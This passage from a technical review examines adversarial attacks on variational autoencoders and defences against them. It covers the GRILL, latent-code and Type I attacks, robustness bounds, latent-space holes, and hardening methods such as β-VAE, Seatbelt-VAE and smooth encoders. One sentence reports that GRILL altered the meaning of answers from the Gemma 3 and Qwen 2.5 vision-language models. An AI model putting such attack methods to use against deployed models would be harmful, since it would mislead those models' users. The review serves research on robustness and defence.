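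The biggest gains also come from the weakest comparisons. Decoding takes a lot of computation on NVAE and DiffAE, so the researchers compared GRILL only with latent attacks on these models, not output attacks. They also ran GRILL on the encoder alone, so D was presumably not the distance between decoded images. On NVAE, the baseline attacked all the levels of latent variables together, although Kuzina and colleagues had found that targeted attacks worked better when they matched only the top few levels. For the defended models, the percentages are relative to a lower level of damage, and the researchers used the baseline that was strongest without the defence, which may not be the strongest with it.

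These doubts concern why GRILL outperforms other attacks and by how much. NVAE is still vulnerable to the damaging perturbations, regardless of how they were found.

The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Removing D and keeping the plain sum made the attack weaker on both NVAE and DiffAE. Using more of NVAE's layers, from 30% up to all of them, made it stronger, and so did giving ill-conditioned layers less weight. These results fit the theory. The paper also shows that GRILL's gradients are larger than the baselines', but a product of distances can have larger gradients simply because of its scale. All the attacks also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate's steps and so largely cancels a uniform shrinkage. If shrunken gradients do stall the baselines, they probably do so more by losing the useful direction than by making the steps too short.

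GRILL needs the same computation per step as a latent attack on NVAE and DiffAE. Its advantage is clearest at small budgets, and the researchers note that the baselines do comparable damage at larger ones. They also tested it on two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Across 300 images, it changed the meaning of Gemma 3's answers more than any of five existing attacks did. For Qwen 2.5, they give only examples.

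GRILL requires white-box access and a continuous latent space, so it doesn't directly extend to vector-quantised VAEs. Such models have had good results against ordinary gradient attacks, but they haven't been tested against GRILL.

### Damage to different groups of faces

An average over 2,000 images can hide large differences between them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) trained VAEs with β = 1, 5 and 10 and ran latent maximum-damage attacks on 60 CelebA training images from each of four groups: young men, young women, old men and old women (the dataset's own labels). They deliberately made the perturbations visible, because weaker ones might have done no damage to some images and left nothing to compare.

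Old women's reconstructions moved furthest. Group size can't fully explain this. Old women are the smallest group in the data, but women were less robust than men overall, even though CelebA has more women than men. Setting β to 5 reduced the damage for every group, though old women were still the worst affected, and at β = 10 the benefit disappeared.

The researchers also gave the attacked reconstructions to classifiers for gender and age. With β = 1, gender accuracy for old women was 58%, the lowest of the four groups, but it had been only 87% on their normal reconstructions. The largest fall was for young men, from 95% to 63%. The age results at β = 5 showed a clearer difference between groups, with accuracy falling from 90% to 77% for old women and by no more than about 3 points for any other group. In the examples the researchers plotted, the attack had moved an old woman's code into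 a neighbourhood of young women's codes, and the decoder produced a younger face.

Each group has 60 images, so that 13-point fall amounts to eight faces, and the exact figures aren't very reliable. The drift towards the majority matters more, because anyone who hasn't seen the original may see nothing wrong with a reconstruction that has turned into a plausible younger face.

### Attacks on the code itself

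If the encoder and decoder are in different places, an attacker may be able to change the code on its way between them without touching the image. In *LatentPoison*, Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017) learned a single vector that turns a neutral face into a smiling one when added to almost any CelebA code, and does the reverse when subtracted. In one experiment on an ordinary pre-trained VAE, a classifier recognised the forged smiles with an average confidence of 0.98, against 0.79 for the VAE's reconstructions of real ones. This difference could make the attack easier to detect. They attribute their success to the nearly linear layout of the latent space, where moving in one direction changes one attribute.

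In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) used ten steps of PGD to compute a separate change for each latent code. On MNIST, a change of length 1 was enough to make the decoder produce an almost black image. PGD as they ran it needs the decoder's gradients, although they say the attacker only needs to see the decoder's outputs.

Two of their results contradict the usual findings for attacks on the input. Deterministic autoencoders were slightly more robust than VAEs on MNIST, with scores of 0.049 and 0.043, though the difference nearly disappeared on CelebA. Stronger disentanglement, which pushes each coordinate of the code to represent a separate feature, made the decoder easier to attack, whereas Camuto and colleagues found that it protects against changed inputs. Both findings about disentanglement could be true if training packs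 the codes more closely together, because a change in the image would then move the code less, but a given move in code space would take the decoder's output further from the original image.

A defence against one kind of attack may therefore not help against the other. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026), which studies a system that sends learned image codes by radio, reports that adversarial training on images gave only limited protection when the attacker interfered with the transmitted code.

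### Big changes that leave the output alone

All the attacks so far look for a small change with a large effect. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) proposed the reverse for classifiers, and *Type I Attack for Generative Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applied it to VAEs. The attacker changes the input as much as possible while keeping the reconstruction the same. On MNIST, the attacked inputs were noise that differed from the original digits by 0.61 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1). The reconstructions differed by only 0.06, less than the VAE's normal reconstruction error of 0.10.

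A continuous encoder that maps 784 pixels to 20 numbers must give some different images the same code, so such inputs have to exist. Sun and colleagues point out that defences against small perturbations don't help here. These defences could also make the problem worse by training the encoder to ignore more of its input. In the extreme case, an autoencoder that outputs the same grey square for every image is perfectly robust to maximum-damage attacks, even though it is useless.

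### What a credible test includes

The grey square is a good reason to report the quality of clean reconstructions next to any robustness score. *NIC-RobustBench* (2025), a toolkit for testing image codecs, includes a measure that takes the difference between how faithfully a codec reproduces the clean image and how faithfully it reproduces the attacked one, so that ordinary compression loss cancels out.

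A credible test of an autoencoder also needs the following:

- A fixed budget in a named norm, repeated at several sizes. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), on detectors that recognise generated images by their reconstruction error, varies both the budget and the number of attack steps.
- Random noise of the same size as a control, as Kos and colleagues used, to separate an adversarial weakness from a general sensitivity to noise. For a VAE, the attacker should also average over the encoder's sampling.
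- Attacks on the output, the latent code and the intermediate layers, from several random starts, keeping the worst result for each image. It isn't enough to run one attack until the damage levels off, because on NVAE and DiffAE the baselines levelled off well below what GRILL reached.
- An adaptive attack if there is a defence, with the baselines tuned again as well. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* warns that VAE defences without guarantees may fall to better attacks, as defences for other kinds of model have.
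- The spread of damage across images and groups, and not only the mean.
- A statement of what the attacker can touch. A test that perturbs only images can't support a claim about codes sent over an open channel.

Even then, the result is a lower bound on the maximum damage, because a better search could find a more damaging attack. Establishing an upper bound requires a proof.

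## Why small input changes move the latent code

A robustness proof has to relate the size of an input change to the size of the change in the reconstruction. Camuto and colleagues partly did this with a bound that depends on how much noise the encoder adds to the code and how steeply the encoder's mean changes with the input. Researchers can measure both quantities, so the bound is also a good starting point for explaining why VAEs are vulnerable.

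### A safe radius around an input

The bound builds on r-robustness: the attacked reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of the normal one. For a VAE, the normal reconstruction is g(μ(x)), the decoder's output for the encoder's mean code. The margin R(x) is the largest radius such that every perturbation with a smaller L2 norm leaves the VAE r-robust. Camuto and colleagues show that

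R(x) ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖_F + higher-order terms.

Here σ_min is the encoder's smallest standard deviation across the code's coordinates, and p is the probability that the reconstruction stays within r when the encoder's own noise is the only disturbance. The probit function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations (0.5 gives 0, and 0.975 gives 1.96). J is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

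The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Divide the latent space into good codes, which decode to within r of the normal reconstruction, and bad codes, which don't. Without an attack, the sampled code is good with probability p, which has to be above one half.
2. An attack shifts the whole Gaussian of possible codes. The VAE stays r-robust until the shift has used up the excess probability, p − 0.5.
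3. Find the decoder for which this happens soonest. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about hypothesis tests, gives the answer: a flat boundary between good and bad codes, at right angles to the coordinate with the least noise. The boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the mean code, so a shift of σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) reaches it.
4. Convert the shift back into a change of the image. For a small δ the code moves by about Jδ, whose length is at most ‖J‖_F · ‖δ‖. Dividing by ‖J‖_F gives the radius.

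With σ_min = 0.1, p = 0.975 and a Jacobian norm of 2, the safe shift of the code is 0.196 and the safe radius is 0.196/2, or about 0.098. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, changes each pixel by 0.0035.

Step 4 drops the higher-order terms, so 0.098 is an estimate, not a certificate. In a network with piecewise-linear activations, the estimate is exact if the whole ball lies within one linear piece, but the formula alone is not enough to determine whether it does.

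The proof also assumes that the attack changes the encoder's mean but not its standard deviations. Camuto and colleagues support this assumption with their finding that most of the damage comes through the mean. But they attacked only 25 images per VAE and used a large L2 limit of 10, which on MNIST allows every pixel to change by 0.36. Their finding is therefore evidence about large attacks more than about barely visible ones.

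In their experiments, the bound rose almost in line with the measured margin. They measured each margin by running maximum-damage attacks at smaller and smaller norms until the reconstruction usually stayed within r. A weak attack would make the measured margins too large.

### Does a noisier encoder help?

According to the formula, doubling σ_min to 0.2 doubles the radius to 0.196 if p stays at 0.975. But more noise also scatters the unattacked reconstructions, which can lower p. If p falls to 0.84, the radius returns to about 0.099. With σ_min = 0.3 and p = 0.6, it is 0.038. At p = 0.5 the radius is zero, because the encoder's own noise ruins the reconstruction half the time.

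Camuto and colleagues suggest that while σ is small, this side effect is usually minor compared with the direct gain. Their own worst-case decoder is a counterexample. If its flat boundary lies 0.196 from the mean code, then p = Φ(0.196/σ), so σ · Φ⁻¹(p) = 0.196 for every σ and extra noise doesn't help. Extra noise can help a fixed decoder if the bad codes form a thin sliver close to the mean, because a noisy code will mostly miss it.

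The measured benefit probably comes from training instead. Camuto and colleagues trained MNIST models with 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to every standard deviation, and the margins grew with the added noise. A decoder trained with more noise had to give similar outputs over a wider neighbourhood of codes. *Variational Autoencoders* (2021) reports an effect on the encoder too, with a larger variance accompanied by a smaller Lipschitz constant for the mean (the largest ratio between a change in the mean and the change in the input that caused it). So σ and J in the bound are not independent, and training with more noise can improve both.

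More encoder noise widens the safe radius but also raises the lower bound on r. Camuto and colleagues give the condition r > √(2 tr Σ), again ignoring higher-order terms, where tr Σ is the total variance of the reconstruction's pixels under the encoder's noise. Take a code of 20 numbers and a linear decoder that moves the image by 10 units for each unit in any coordinate. If the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, the condition is r > 6.3, and with σ = 0.2 it is r > 12.6. Camuto and colleagues call this condition necessary, but their proof uses Markov's inequality and shows only that it is sufficient, so a smaller r may also work. In their experiments, the smallest workable r still rose with the noise, so a wide safe radius may only guarantee a poor reconstruction.

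### The directions an encoder stretches most

The Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian J combines the stretching in every direction, but an attacker needs only one direction. In the linear approximation that Kuzina and colleagues used in 2021, the best perturbation follows the direction that J stretches most. Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, also account for the encoder's randomness by using a pullback metric. This metric measures the distance between two images by how far apart the encoder puts their codes.

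For a small change δ, the expected squared distance between the codes is δᵀGδ, with

G = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ,

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the encoder's means and standard deviations. The eigenvalues of G are squared stretch factors. Under an L2 budget, the best small perturbation lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the code has two coordinates, and σ is constant. Let the means be μ₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and μ₂ = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The eigenvalues of G are then 8 and 0.5. All the changes below have an L2 length of 0.1.

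| Change to the pixels | Change in the code | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Both brighter by 0.071 | (0.283, 0) | 0.283 |
| Only the first brighter, by 0.1 | (0.2, 0.05) | 0.206 |
| First brighter, second darker, by 0.071 | (0, 0.071) | 0.071 |

The attacker brightens both pixels, which moves the code four times as far as the least effective change does. The gap is much wider in higher dimensions. If an encoder stretches only one of 784 input directions, random noise typically moves the code 1/28 as far as an attack of the same size. This helps explain why random noise had so little effect in Kos and colleagues' control.

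Camuto and colleagues' bound is loose when an encoder stretches many directions by similar amounts, because it uses the Frobenius norm instead of the largest stretch factor. In the two-pixel example, the two are close (2.92 and 2.83), so the safe radius is only slightly smaller than necessary. But if an encoder stretches 20 directions equally, the Frobenius norm is about 4.5 times the largest stretch factor, and the safe radius is too small by the same factor. Step 4 of the proof would work just as well with the largest stretch factor.

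Khan and Storkey tested the idea with single steps along the top eigenvector, which changed reconstructions of digits, clothes and faces without the usual search. They also trained 50 β-VAEs on each of two datasets, with KL weights β from 0.01 to 10, and found that the largest eigenvalue fell as β rose. Their plots of damage against step size are harder to interpret because the attack, as the paper defines it, multiplies the nominal step by the eigenvalue. A model with larger eigenvalues therefore gets a larger perturbation at the same nominal step.

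The eigenvalues of G also depend on the units of the latent space. If we halve every code and every σ, and have the decoder double its input, the eigenvalues fall to a quarter of their original values, but the reconstructions don't change and no attack becomes harder. The ratio σ_min/‖J‖_F in the earlier bound doesn't change either.

Kuzina and colleagues found that with larger β the attacked codes moved less, yet in targeted attacks the reconstructions ended up closer to the target's reconstruction than to the original's. One likely reason is that the codes are packed more tightly, so a shorter move can reach another image. Khan and Storkey define a version of the metric that includes the decoder's stretching, so it doesn't depend on units, but their main results use the encoder alone.

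### Holes between the codes

Stretch factors describe how the code moves, but they don't explain why training produces such an encoder or why the decoder does badly with the new code. Khan and Storkey attribute both to a mismatch between the prior and the aggregated posterior, which is the average of the encoder's distributions over the training images.

The ELBO trades off accurate reconstruction against closeness to the prior. This can leave holes in the latent space, where the prior has high density but few training images are encoded. Training does little to constrain the decoder's output there. On this view, an attack succeeds by pushing the code from a region dense in training codes into one of these holes.

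Glazunov and Zarras (2023) explain in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* that "hole" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a place where two neighbouring codes decode to very different outputs, or a region with high prior density and low aggregated-posterior density. The two are related but not obviously the same. *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (2021) reports experiments on text in which holes were densely distributed throughout the latent space and output was worse where they were denser. For the decoder, the holes were not really vacant, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that they hold no useful information.

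Holes in the latent space do not by themselves make the encoder sensitive to small input changes, so they are a weak explanation for why the code moves so far. They could, however, make a bad output worse.

An attack can also succeed by moving the code into a populated region of the latent space rather than a hole. Latent matching moves the code onto that of an ordinary image, and the decoder reproduces this target well because it was trained on such codes. Even some untargeted attacks end up in populated regions. In face experiments by Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, the code for an image of an old woman moved to a region of codes for young women.

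*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* gives a more direct counterexample. It limits the Lipschitz constants of the VAE's encoder and decoder, which makes guarantees possible. In plots of models with a two-dimensional code, the codes of these VAEs were spread so widely that they barely overlapped with the prior, while those of standard VAEs clustered around it. The models built for robustness therefore had the larger gap between codes and prior. A large gap is compatible with robustness as long as a small input change can't move the code into it.

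### Low density for one image is not a hole

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, propose something that sounds similar. Their hypothesis is that the attacked code lands where the true posterior, the distribution of codes that could have produced this particular image, has little probability. They tested it on MNIST by comparing the posterior probabilities of the clean code z_r and the attacked code z_a, given the clean image x_r:

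log p(x_r|z_r) + log p(z_r) − log p(x_r|z_a) − log p(z_a).

The intractable p(x_r) cancels out. A large value means the attacked code is a much worse explanation of the clean image. As the hypothesis predicts, the values fell after a correction step that moves codes towards higher posterior probability.

But a successful attack makes this number large almost by definition. If z_a decodes to a boot and x_r is a sandal, log p(x_r|z_a) is very low, even if z_a is surrounded by the codes of a thousand other boots. The test shows that the code is wrong for this image, but not whether it lies in a hole.

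A lemma in the same paper seems to put the fault in the encoder's approximation, but it needs only smoothness, so its result also holds for a smooth encoder. It shows that the KL divergence between the true posteriors of the clean and attacked images shrinks faster than the size of the perturbation. If the true posterior hardly moved while the encoder's distribution moved a lot, the encoder would have to be wrong, but the lemma doesn't show that the true posterior hardly moves. Near zero, the divergence between two slightly shifted distributions is quadratic in the shift for any smooth family, however steep. For a one-dimensional Gaussian code with standard deviation 0.1 and a mean that moves 50 times as far as the input, the divergence is 125,000 times the squared input change. This also shrinks faster than the input change, yet an input change of 0.01 gives 12.5 nats.

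The better evidence that the encoder is at fault comes from an experiment by Kuzina and colleagues. They started at the attacked code and sampled towards the true posterior of the attacked image, without using the clean image, and the reconstructions came closer to the normal ones. That would be surprising if the attack had moved the true posterior as far as it moved the encoder's output.

### Glazunov's case for holes

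Glazunov and Zarras treat holes as useful for detecting outliers, inputs unlike anything in the training data. They limited the encoder's Lipschitz constant so that every input had to land in the same bounded region. They argue that outliers then end up in the holes because the rest of the region is already occupied.

The detection method draws several codes z from the encoder's distribution for an input x, computes log p(x|z) for each, and takes the standard deviation. In a hole in the latent space, neighbouring codes decode to very different outputs, so the standard deviation is high. When the model was trained on clothing images and the outliers were digits, a randomly chosen outlier scored higher than a randomly chosen normal image 99.7% of the time. The figure was 91.8% when the model was trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and the outliers were house numbers.

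They then limited the decoder's Lipschitz constant as well, to values from 10 down to 1. Detection got worse as the decoder got smoother, which they take to confirm that holes are responsible. The result confirms that the method needs a steep decoder, and steepness is a hole in the first of the two senses, but it doesn't establish that few training codes are nearby.

Those experiments didn't involve attacks. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, Glazunov (2025) reports that adversarial examples also gravitate towards the holes, and uses this to separate normal inputs, outliers and two kinds of adversarial input. Glazunov goes further in one of the propositions accompanying the thesis, which claims that holes, though often considered undesirable, "enable the model to deal with both out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs".

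Khan and Storkey and Glazunov can both be right about the same model, despite the apparent contradiction. Khan and Storkey care about the reconstruction, which a hole can ruin, while Glazunov wants a warning, which a hole can provide. They would disagree about whether to fill the holes, because doing so could remove the signal that the detector relies on.

The claim about adversarial inputs doesn't extend to every attack, though. The attacks that the thesis covers include FGSM and Carlini–Wagner, which researchers designed to fool classifiers, without regard to a VAE's holes. Someone attacking the VAE itself can aim for a populated region of the latent space, as latent matching already does, so checking whether the code falls in a hole can't detect that attack.

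### Encoders that fail on their own decoder's images

Another cause is that training doesn't check how the encoder handles images the VAE itself generates. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) tested this. If a code is decoded and the result is encoded again, a consistent encoder should return something close to the original code. The encoders of ordinary VAEs often don't, and when Cemgil and colleagues repeated the cycle on coloured digits, the images drifted away from the starting digit.

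The ELBO depends on the encoder's output only at the training images. Even a perfect optimum on a finite training set therefore doesn't determine how the encoder behaves on other inputs, which include adversarial ones by construction.

Training can leave an encoder free to respond strongly to changes that never occur in the training images. Suppose that images have two pixels, the second pixel is 0 in every training image, and the decoder turns a code z into the image (z, 0). The encoders μ = x₁ and μ = x₁ + 5x₂ then give the same code for every training image, so they have the same ELBO. But raising the second pixel by 0.1 doesn't change the first encoder's code, while it moves the second's by 0.5. The second encoder is sensitive to this pixel because nothing in training penalised that sensitivity, not because of a hole in the latent space.

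The example also shows a limit of the consistency idea, because both encoders are perfectly consistent on the decoder's images, whose second pixel is also 0. Consistency rules out the steep encoder only if the generated images include some noise in that pixel. This fits a result in *Variational Autoencoders*, where adding noise to the training inputs also lowered the Lipschitz constant of the encoder's mean.

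One experiment by Cemgil and colleagues comes close to isolating the encoder's role. They froze the decoder of a trained VAE and trained the encoder further, using only images that the decoder generated. A simple classifier then predicted the digit from the latent code while PGD attacked the image with an L∞ budget of 0.1. Accuracy under attack rose from 5.8% before the extra training to 72.8% after it. Since the decoder did not change, much of the fragility must have come from the encoder, unless the extra training merely made PGD's gradients less useful. The experiment measured only classification accuracy, so it is weaker evidence about the quality of the decoded images.

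### What would separate the explanations

Training does not constrain how sharply the encoder's output changes away from the data. Small input changes in some directions can therefore move the latent code a long way, and an attacker finds the direction that moves it most. Whether the shift matters depends on its size relative to the encoder's noise and on what the decoder does at the new code. Holes in the latent space, where few training inputs are encoded, affect only the decoder's response.

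The main disagreement is over whether the mismatch with the prior causes the vulnerability. Raising β can't settle this, because it simultaneously narrows the mismatch, widens the encoder's distributions and makes its mean less sensitive to the input. Khan and Storkey's own remedy, which trains on blends of images and codes, can't settle it either, because it both fills holes in the latent space and constrains the encoder between training images.

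A cleaner experiment would freeze the decoder and the codes of the training images, then retrain the encoder to change only its slope around those images. The holes would stay in place, so if attacks became much weaker, the slope would be the main cause. To measure how much the holes add, researchers could move codes equal distances, in units of the encoder's noise, into sparse and populated regions and compare the damage.

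A different test is needed to tell whether the vulnerability comes from the encoder or the generative model. Kuzina and colleagues started their sampler only at the attacked code, where a short run may get stuck. Adding a second run from the clean code, with the attacked image as the input to both, would be more informative. If both runs settled near the clean code, the vulnerability would come from the encoder's approximation. If both settled near the attacked code, the attack would have moved the decoder's own posterior, and even a perfect encoder would be vulnerable.

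## Training and inference methods that harden VAEs

Most defences for VAEs change the training so that an attack moves the latent code less or the decoder's output changes less when the code moves. The main exception leaves the trained VAE unchanged and corrects the latent code before decoding it.

A defence built into training changes the model's weights, so any white-box attack on the trained model is run against the defence too. The attack isn't necessarily adaptive, because an attacker who understands the defence may choose a different loss or attack a different part of the network. These choices made a large difference in attacks on DRAW and NVAE.

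### Heavier penalties on the latent code

The simplest defence is the β-VAE, which multiplies the ELBO's KL penalty by a number β above 1. This pushes the encoder's means towards 0 and its standard deviations towards 1, so the codes of different images overlap more and the decoder has to map neighbouring codes to similar images. It also blurs the reconstructions, because the code loses any detail that improves the reconstruction by less than the penalty for encoding it. For example, a coordinate with μ = 3 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of about 6.3 nats in an ordinary VAE and 32 nats when β = 5.

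Training with a larger β makes VAEs more robust in some settings, but not reliably. Kuzina and colleagues (2022) trained models with β = 2, 5 and 10 and kept the most robust one. They attacked the encoder with an L∞ budget of 0.1 and measured the structural similarity between clean and attacked reconstructions, where 1 means identical. Similarity rose from 0.36 to 0.75 on ColorMNIST, a version of MNIST with coloured digits, but only from 0.70 to 0.75 on MNIST, and it fell from 0.59 to 0.52 on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Reconstruction error on clean images rose by 25% to 42%. Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, found a small gain on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.58 to 0.66, but they used different networks and an L2 budget of 1.

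Willetts and colleagues propose a more selective penalty. A β-VAE pushes the code distribution of every image towards the same prior, which erases information about the image. Their alternative penalises only the total correlation, which measures how far the coordinates of the code are from being independent across the whole training set:

objective = ELBO − (β − 1) · KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)).

Here q(z) is the aggregated posterior and q(zⱼ) is the distribution of its j-th coordinate. Suppose half the training images have codes near (1, 1) and the other half near (−1, −1). Each coordinate then predicts the other, and the total correlation is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the codes spread evenly over all four corners, including (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the penalty falls to zero. The penalty therefore helps to fill some holes but not others, because the area around (0, 0) can stay empty without increasing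 the penalty.

On CelebA, the encoder's standard deviations levelled off in the β-VAE but kept growing under the total-correlation penalty, and reconstruction quality fell less with the penalty. On three datasets, of simple shapes, chairs and rendered faces, attacks ended further from their target when β was above 1, although the effect sometimes weakened at the largest values. Willetts and colleagues borrowed the penalty from research on disentanglement but found no simple relationship between a model's disentanglement and its robustness to attack.

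A blurry model can look robust because it can't reproduce the attacker's target. Willetts and colleagues checked for this by comparing the attack's distance from its target with the model's error in reconstructing that target without an attack. For latent attacks, the distance grew faster than the error, so blur doesn't explain the robustness. For output attacks, the difference was much less clear.

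Other researchers had mixed results with the total correlation penalty. Saseendran and colleagues found gains on all four of their datasets, but Kuzina and colleagues found no consistent improvement over an ordinary VAE. Batch size may be one reason, because estimating the total correlation accurately takes large batches, and with small ones the penalty behaves much like that of a β-VAE. Willetts and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images.

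### The Seatbelt-VAE

To keep reconstructions sharp, Willetts and colleagues moved the penalty to a VAE with several levels of latent variables. They first tried a chain of levels in which the decoder receives only the lowest, but the penalty didn't help. They suspect this was because the attacker only needed to control that level. In their final design, the Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder receives every level and the penalty applies to the top one.

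With four levels and the largest β, the attacker's final loss was about 10 million times higher than for an ordinary VAE, while the negative log-likelihood of the target image under the attacked code roughly doubled. The likelihood is a better guide to the effect on the images. The loss is a poor one because it is a sum of KL divergences, which can grow enormously when the encoder's distributions are narrow, even if the codes are no further apart.

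Willetts and colleagues also trained classifiers on the latent codes and then attacked the encoder:

| Model | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 72% | 15% | 57% | 16% |
| Total-correlation penalty, one level | 69% | 46% | 49% | 26% |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% | 48% | 39% |

The Seatbelt-VAE did best under attack on both datasets, though on CIFAR-10 it lost nine points of clean accuracy. On CelebA at β = 20, it preserved facial details that the one-level model lost.

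These attacks penalised distortion instead of fixing a budget, so the models didn't all face perturbations of the same size. Willetts and colleagues report that the optimiser barely changed the input images when attacking the Seatbelt-VAE. They take this as a sign of robustness, but a stalled search would give the same result. They did try several versions of the attack, and targeting all levels together worked slightly better than targeting only the top or bottom one. A fixed-budget attack that also used the intermediate layers would be a harder test.

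### Training the encoder on inputs it would otherwise never see

The ELBO doesn't constrain how the encoder maps images outside the training set. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, using a VAE small enough to write out as tables of probabilities. The decoder's table became smooth during training, but the encoder's entries for inputs missing from the data depended entirely on their initial values.

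Their remedy, the smooth encoder, is a form of adversarial training without labels:

1. For a training image x, use PGD to find an image x′ within a chosen radius whose code distribution is as far as possible from that of x.
2. Compute the usual reconstruction error for x, and the usual prior penalty for the codes of both images.
3. Add a penalty on the distance between the two code distributions, and update the weights.

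The VAE never has to reconstruct x′, so the decoder receives the same training signal as before. The distance is a Wasserstein distance, here the smallest average squared distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. For Gaussians with independent coordinates, it is ‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖σ − σ′‖², apart from a smoothing term that the method adds. Unlike a KL divergence, it doesn't grow without bound as the encoder's noise shrinks.

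Searching for x′ slows training. The Autoencoding VAE (AVAE) avoids this search by using images from the VAE's own decoder. It encodes a training image to a code z, decodes z, and encodes the result to a second code z′. The objective then penalizes z′ for being unlikely under a Gaussian with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ² in each coordinate, where ρ is a constant just below 1. If z′ differs from ρz by 0.5 in one coordinate, the squared-error part of the penalty is 0.66 nats at ρ = 0.9 and 6.3 nats at ρ = 0.99. Cemgil and colleagues treat the decoder as fixed in this extra term so that training can't reduce the penalty by changing the decoder's images.

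The AVAE paper compared both methods on ColorMNIST by attacking a classifier that predicts the digit from the latent code. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Training | No attack | L∞ 0.1 | L∞ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth encoder, radius 0.1 | 94% | 89% | 2% |
| Smooth encoder, radius 0.2 | 95% | 92% | 87% |
| AVAE | 97% | 88% | 55% |
| AVAE with smooth encoder, radius 0.1 | 97% | 94% | 25% |
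| AVAE with smooth encoder, radius 0.2 | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| AVAE training added to a finished VAE | 94% | 73% | 21% |

An ordinary VAE that Kuzina and colleagues trained themselves scored 4% and 2% under the two attacks. The smooth encoder trained at radius 0.1 has almost no protection at twice that radius, so its robustness doesn't extend far beyond the attacks it was trained on. The AVAE's score declines more gradually, and its training requires no attacks. Combining the two methods improved robustness at the smaller radius but reduced it at the larger one.

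The defences' effect on image quality is uncertain. The same experiments gave reconstruction errors between 1,372 and 1,379 for all six models, against 261 for Kuzina and colleagues' ordinary VAE. Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake and contacted the researchers. The narrow range also makes a difference in measurement seem more likely than a loss of quality caused by the defences.

### Does robustness have to reduce image quality?

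Saseendran and colleagues argue that a deterministic autoencoder can be robust without sacrificing image quality. Their encoder outputs a single code for each image instead of a distribution, and training fits the codes of the whole dataset to a mixture of Gaussians, so that similar images form clusters. Adding Gaussian noise to each code before decoding keeps the decoder smooth.

One training method attacks each image with a single FGSM step that moves its code as far as it can, and requires the attacked codes to fit the same mixture as the clean ones. An attack could still swap the codes of two images without changing the overall distribution. To penalize such swaps, the training also compares each image's rank among the clean codes with its rank among the attacked codes, in every coordinate. A further term rewards correlation between the two sets of codes.

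They then ran the same attacks on all the main training defences. The table shows the similarity between clean and attacked reconstructions under a maximum-damage attack with an L2 budget of 3, equal to changing every MNIST pixel by 0.11. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The Lipschitz-VAE limits how fast the outputs of its encoder and decoder can change as their inputs change.

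| Model | Similarity, MNIST | Similarity, SVHN | Similarity, CelebA | FID, MNIST | FID, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 43.2 | 69.5 |
| β-VAE | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 42.7 | 75.7 |
| Total-correlation penalty | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 45.6 | 75.1 |
| Lipschitz-VAE | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 59.5 | 77.9 |
| Smooth encoder | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 47.3 | 72.7 |
| AVAE | 0.65 | not tested | not tested | 48.5 | not tested |
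| Regularised deterministic autoencoder | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 39.4 | 52.0 |

The deterministic model has the best score in every column, but much of its advantage in FID comes from the underlying autoencoder rather than the hardening. The fairest comparison is with the same autoencoder trained without attacks. On MNIST, hardening raised its similarity from 0.37 to 0.82, while its FID rose only from 38.9 to 39.4. This is good evidence that hardening has little effect on generated images, at least on MNIST. But FID doesn't measure how faithfully a model reconstructs a particular image, which matters more for compression. Saseendran and colleagues warn that tying clean and attacked codes together too strongly will damage reconstructions.

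A classifier on the latent codes was also robust. On MNIST, an attack with an L2 budget of 1 reduced its accuracy from 96% to 92%, while the accuracy of a classifier on an ordinary VAE fell from 92% to 59%. However, the attack steered each code towards that of another image and didn't directly maximise the classifier's error, so an attack that did might reduce accuracy further. An iteration of smooth-encoder training took about twice as long as an iteration of this method. SRL-VAE, a 2025 method for the encoders inside image generators, also uses adversarial training, and its paper claims better image quality.

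### A margin with a proof

Every gain so far depends on the attacks that researchers happened to run. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* gives a guarantee against all perturbations below a certain size. The paper extends r-robustness from a probability of one half to any chosen probability ε. A VAE is (r, ε)-robust to a perturbation δ if

P(‖g(z_δ) − g(z)‖ ≤ r) > ε,

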